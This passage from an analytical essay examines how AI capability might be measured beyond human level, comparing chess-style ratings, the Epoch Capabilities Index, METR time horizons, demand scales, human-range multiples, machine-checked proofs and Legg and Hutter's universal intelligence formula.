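Level 5 also has no grades within it. No person has ever had a chess rating of 2900, so programs rated 2900 and 3600 would both outperform everyone and count as "Superhuman", even though the stronger one would take about 98% of the points in a match between them. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose have the same limit, because no system can outperform more than 100% of a sample.

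### Letting systems compete

Chess programs get their ratings mostly from games against each other, so a rating of 3600 is still meaningful when no human plays well enough to test the program. The rules determine who won, and a beginner can check the result.

In most other work, somebody has to judge the winner. On some chatbot leaderboards, people compare two anonymous answers to the same question, and their votes determine chess-style ratings. This is reasonable for travel plans, but if two systems each proposed a treatment for a rare cancer, most voters could judge only which proposal was clearer or sounded more confident. As the systems' abilities moved further beyond the voters' own, the ratings would depend less on the proposals' medical merit and more on their persuasiveness.

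Developers can avoid this problem by choosing contests that need no expert judge. For instance, one system could write a program and another could try to break into it. That would rank the systems by their skill in computer security, but not in medicine.

A high rating can also hide a weakness that all the usual opponents share. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that ranked among the best in the world. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for blind spots. Judged by its results against ordinary opponents, the Go program was far stronger than any person, but it didn't outperform 100% of humans.

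### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models rarely compete directly, but they take many of the same tests. Epoch AI uses this overlap to place them on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. There may be no single test that can usefully compare a very weak model with a very strong one, because the weak one gets nothing right on the hard tests and the strong one gets everything right on the easy ones. Models of middling ability connect the two because they get useful scores on some easy tests and some hard ones.

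Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that relates a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI uses the known scores to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The formula closely resembles the one for chess ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

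The benchmark scores don't determine where the scale should start or how large a point should be. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers used ice and boiling water to set 0 and 100. Both reference points are AI models, so an ECI score doesn't show how a system compares with people.

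Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 has no meaning on its own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns against reading absolute values and points out that the index, like chess ratings, has no maximum. Differences between scores are more informative. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150, so Fable 5.2 is about as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length.

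The effect of a point on a model's test results depends on the test. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but with different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ten points are worth 20 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 47 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

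### Are ECI points equal steps?

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in score from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether benchmarks can support such claims. It argues that better scores are some evidence that one model is better than another, but that a small increase in score could mean a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

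The objection has merit because the equal steps come from the choice of curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, bend the curve to match, and predict the same scores. The main defense is that one simple curve fits many tests. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that it explained 81% of the variation on average. That is a good reason to use the scale, but it doesn't prove that the steps are equal independently of the curve.

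The models' order is more certain than the distances between their scores, except when the scores are close. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so Fable 5's lead of less than a point is weak evidence that it is more capable.

The order of models can also depend on the subject, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Astra's overall score had risen to 169 by November, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive.

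A high ECI doesn't show that a model can do a job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### When a model gets everything right

The index has no maximum, but the tests it is based on do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described Astra's scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, and its 100% on the security test ExploitBench, as the limit of what the tests can measure.

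On the older ARC-AGI puzzles, the formula gives an expected score of 99.8% for a model rated 174 on Epoch AI's index and 99.97% for one rated 184. The difference is less than one question in 400, and a few mistakes in the answer key would hide it. Epoch AI also treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9% when it fits the curve. It leaves a model out of the index unless at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. A much stronger model could therefore be impossible to place until somebody wrote harder tests.

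Ho and colleagues noticed a related problem with new benchmarks. The method probably overestimates how hard a test is when hardly any model can do it yet, because nearly all the scores are close to zero. The top of the scale is therefore the least certain part at any given time.

Test writers can make tests harder as long as somebody can mark them. In a conventional exam, the examiner has to know the answers, so the exam can't go beyond what the most knowledgeable people know. To go further, test writers need questions that nobody can answer but whose answers people or computers can check.

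### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI against human working time, a unit people already understand. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run an AI model on the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

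Unlike the ECI scale, a scale in hours has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one model's horizon twice another's. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale predicted the logarithm of the horizon quite well, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

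The horizon falls steeply if a user needs more than an even chance of success. Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu's two figures imply a β of about 0.59. If the same curve held for stricter requirements, Astra's horizon would be:

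| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The 99% figure is particularly doubtful, because at that level a few badly written tasks can change the result. But the table shows why a rung based on time horizons would have to include a success rate.

Time horizons have a more basic problem above the human range, because they depend on people finishing the tasks. Suppose METR wanted to time three people on each of 50 tasks that take about 1,000 hours, or six months. That would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person. METR could ask experts to estimate the times instead, but it would then be comparing AI with guesses about how long people would take.

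A task that nobody has completed has no completion time to record. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, from 1859 until 2026. Before the proof, a researcher could have said only that the task took people more than 167 years.

A researcher could try to fill the gap by converting ECI scores into hours. Ho and colleagues did this to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But the conversion relies on models for which both figures are known, and it may not hold for stronger ones. If the horizon doubled with every 5 ECI points, starting from GPT-5's three hours, Astra's ECI of 166 would imply a horizon of about 28 hours, more than twice Huxiu's figure. This is only a rough check because the two figures may rest on different tasks. Even a perfect conversion wouldn't show what "a thousand years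 of human work" means for a problem that people might never solve, however long they worked.

### Counting the people who could do it

Another method starts by rating the difficulty of each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or modeling other people's minds. A rater gives each question a level from 0 to 5+ on every scale, using written descriptions and examples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

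A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided the question doesn't demand a higher level of any other ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many copies of the hardest questions would push that score below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Testers therefore can't lower a model's grade on these scales just by including more hard questions of the same kind, which removes one problem for AGI ladders.

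The levels have a definition in terms of people. A question is at level *l* if a random group of 10^*l* people would contain at least one who answers correctly, 95% of the time. This is the sampling calculation again. A group of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including someone who can answer if about 3 people in 1,000 can. For the whole world, the levels come out as follows:

| Level | Size of the group | People alive who could answer |
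|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | About 24 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | About 240,000 |
| 7 | 10 million | About 2,400 |
| 9 | 1 billion | About 24 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2 or 3 |
| 11 | 100 billion | Probably none |

Zhou and colleagues want to extend the scales from 5+ to 10+, because AI is improving quickly and they have very few good questions at the top levels. The table shows that the definition of level 10 already requires a group larger than the world's population, and level 11 would require an even larger one.

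In practice, the scale would probably fail earlier. The levels depend on raters' judgment, loosely calibrated against how many people complete each stage of education, because nobody tests 100,000 people on each question. The human raters disagreed about some questions that were beyond their expertise. Deciding whether 2,400 people or only 24 could solve a problem in algebraic geometry would be much harder.

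Zhou and colleagues designed these as ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 would make twice the demand of one at level 3. That is hard to accept, because by their own rule only about a thousandth as many people can answer the level 6 question. The levels are more like earthquake magnitudes, where each step multiplies the underlying quantity, and calling magnitude 6 "twice" magnitude 3 would be misleading. Even so, other testers can check a claim such as "level 5 in logical reasoning" with fresh questions.

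### Multiples of the human range

In its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The unit of measurement comes from differences between people, but the scale can continue above the human range.

It works neatly for chess. If the best player is rated 2850 and a typical professional 2500, the gap is 350 points. A superintelligent chess program must beat the best player's rating by twice that gap, so it needs 3550. The strongest programs, at more than 3600, pass. But if the definition of a professional is widened so that the typical one is rated 2400, the requirement rises to 3750 and the same programs fail.

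The definition also needs a scale with equal steps, which few tasks have. Suppose a typical proofreader misses 5 errors in every 100 and the best one misses 1. If the gap is a difference, it is 4 errors, and a superintelligence would have to miss 8 fewer than the best proofreader, or minus 7, which is impossible. If the gap is a ratio, the best proofreader misses a fifth as many errors as the typical one, and a superintelligence would have to miss a twenty-fifth as many as the best, or 4 in 10,000, which is demanding but possible. "Twice the gap" could therefore mean two different things unless someone specifies how to measure it.

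The top of the human range is also the hardest part to measure. If testers overlook a better proofreader, they get both the starting point and the unit wrong. An error of 50 points in the best chess rating would move the requirement by 150 points.

Chojecki's scale comes close to this approach but doesn't grade anything above the human range. It converts each raw result *r* into (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*), where *L* could be the result of a well-tuned AI agent and *U* that of a team of experts, then caps the score at 1. The cap gives a system slightly better than the experts the same score as one that is vastly better. Without it, a system that exceeded the experts by twice the distance between *L* and *U* would score 3.

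Chojecki's upper levels depend instead on how fast a system improves itself. He proves that, under certain conditions, a self-improving system at his level 3 eventually reaches level 5, which he identifies with superintelligence. But improvement has to be measured, and his basic task scores run from 0 to 1. On a fixed set of tasks, the measured improvement therefore has to stop even if the system keeps improving.

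### Results that no person had obtained

A system can also show that it has exceeded human ability by producing something people had tried and failed to produce. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

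The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes both proofs of VP ≠ VNP in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Each comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but they don't have to be as good at mathematics as the system to establish that the proof is correct. No other substitute is as good for marking work beyond the examiner's ability.

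It also provides a proper acceptance test. Before November, someone could have written "produce a proof of VP ≠ VNP that Lean accepts" as a rung, and two companies would have reached it on the same day. The test would not have needed a sample of people or a panel to interpret the word "general".

The proofs establish less about human ability. They show that no person had proved the conjecture, but a mathematician might have done it in 2030. The evidence that people couldn't have proved it is stronger if many able mathematicians tried for a long time, but nobody records how many hours mathematicians spend on failed attempts. Solving an obscure problem that only three people had looked at would be weak evidence of superhuman ability.

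The proofs alone also don't show whose system was better, since both companies passed. There is no agreed way to decide whether VP ≠ VNP was harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or by how much. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the VP ≠ VNP result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", but he was judging its importance, not its difficulty.

Problems that can be made steadily harder help with grading above the human range. Numbers with more digits are generally harder to factor, for example, and anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Testers could use ever longer numbers to set as many levels as they wanted, without any human reference. But a system could reach higher levels through faster chips or one clever method while remaining very poor at everything else.

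Most work that matters can't be checked like this. If a system proposed a better pension policy than any economist could devise, people might need thirty years to find out, and they would still argue about what would have happened otherwise.

### A formula with a top

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers every kind of task and does have a highest possible score. Legg later co-wrote the Levels of AGI paper. Their aim, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), was a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system, whether or not it resembled a person. The formula is:

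Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it.
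- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results over all environments that a computer could produce.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs a 20-bit program has about one in a million. The agent therefore gets most of its score from simple environments, but every environment has some weight.

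The formula doesn't refer to humans, so its scale continues above the human level. It also has an end point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent has the maximum score exactly when no other agent would do better on average under the chosen weights. Hutter had already described such an agent, called AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But a theoretical end point could still be useful, as absolute zero is for temperature.

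The trouble lies in K. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs it. A maze might take 10 bits to describe on a machine with a built-in command for drawing mazes and 13 bits on another. Suppose that two agents differ in two environments and do equally well in all the others:

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score if the maze weighs 8 times as much | Score if the card game weighs 8 times as much |
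|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Agent Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

The scores here use the smaller weight as their unit. A difference of three bits is enough to change which agent is more intelligent.

Changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. In many uses of the theory this hardly matters, because it makes little difference to programs millions of bits long. It matters more for Υ, which turns bits into powers of two, so a shift of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

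Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or hostile choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". Hutter had helped invent both AIXI and the measure he was criticizing.

They also proved that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other agent dominates it by doing at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. Dominance therefore can't rank any two agents, so the ranking comes entirely from the weights.

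The choice of reference machine therefore sets the task weighting that the AGI ladders lack. A shipping company could choose a machine with built-in commands for ports, tides and cargo. Shipping problems would then have short programs and therefore large weights, so the agent with the highest Υ would be good at shipping. A hospital would choose a different machine, because each organization would be building its own mission into the formula. An AI company that only wanted to measure intelligence would have no such reason to prefer one machine to another.

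Choosing a sensible machine with no such special commands would probably rule out the most perverse weightings, but there is no agreed test for which machine is neutral. Favoring simple environments can be defended as principled, but it brings its own bias. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent that was brilliant only in complicated environments, such as running an economy, would get little credit for it.

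### What each substitute can do

| Substitute | Can it order systems? | Can it certify a rung? | Can it state a distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head ratings | Yes, at the contest they play | Yes, for a stated rating in that contest | Between systems, as an expected score |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, unless the scores are close | Only a number, not the ability to do a job | Between systems, if its points are equal steps |
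| Time horizon | Yes, while people can finish the tasks | Yes, with a stated set of tasks and success rate | Yes, in hours of human work |
| Demand scales | Yes, one ability at a time | Yes, where good questions exist | Only roughly, by how few people could answer |
| Multiples of the human range | Only if another scale already does | Yes, once someone has specified the scale and the people | Yes, in human gaps |
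| Results no person had obtained | Rarely | Yes, for that result | No |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | In theory, once someone has chosen a machine | Not in practice | In theory, even to the top |

Ordering systems above the human range is the easiest of the three. The systems only have to attempt the same hard tasks, and something other than expert opinion has to settle the outcome. Certifying that a system has reached a rung is also possible, but the most convincing certificates cover narrow achievements. A computer could check a system's proof that VP ≠ VNP, but no comparable check can confirm that the system is better than everyone at most cognitive tasks.

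Nearly all the distances in the table are between two systems or between a system and people. They can support a statement such as "this model is 24 points above GPT-5" but not "we are 80% of the way to superintelligence", which also requires the position of superintelligence on the same scale. The AI Futures Project sets that position by definition, so its distances are only as reliable as the scale it uses. Legg and Hutter's measure has a real maximum, but nobody can calculate how far away it is, and choosing another reference machine would move the maximum.
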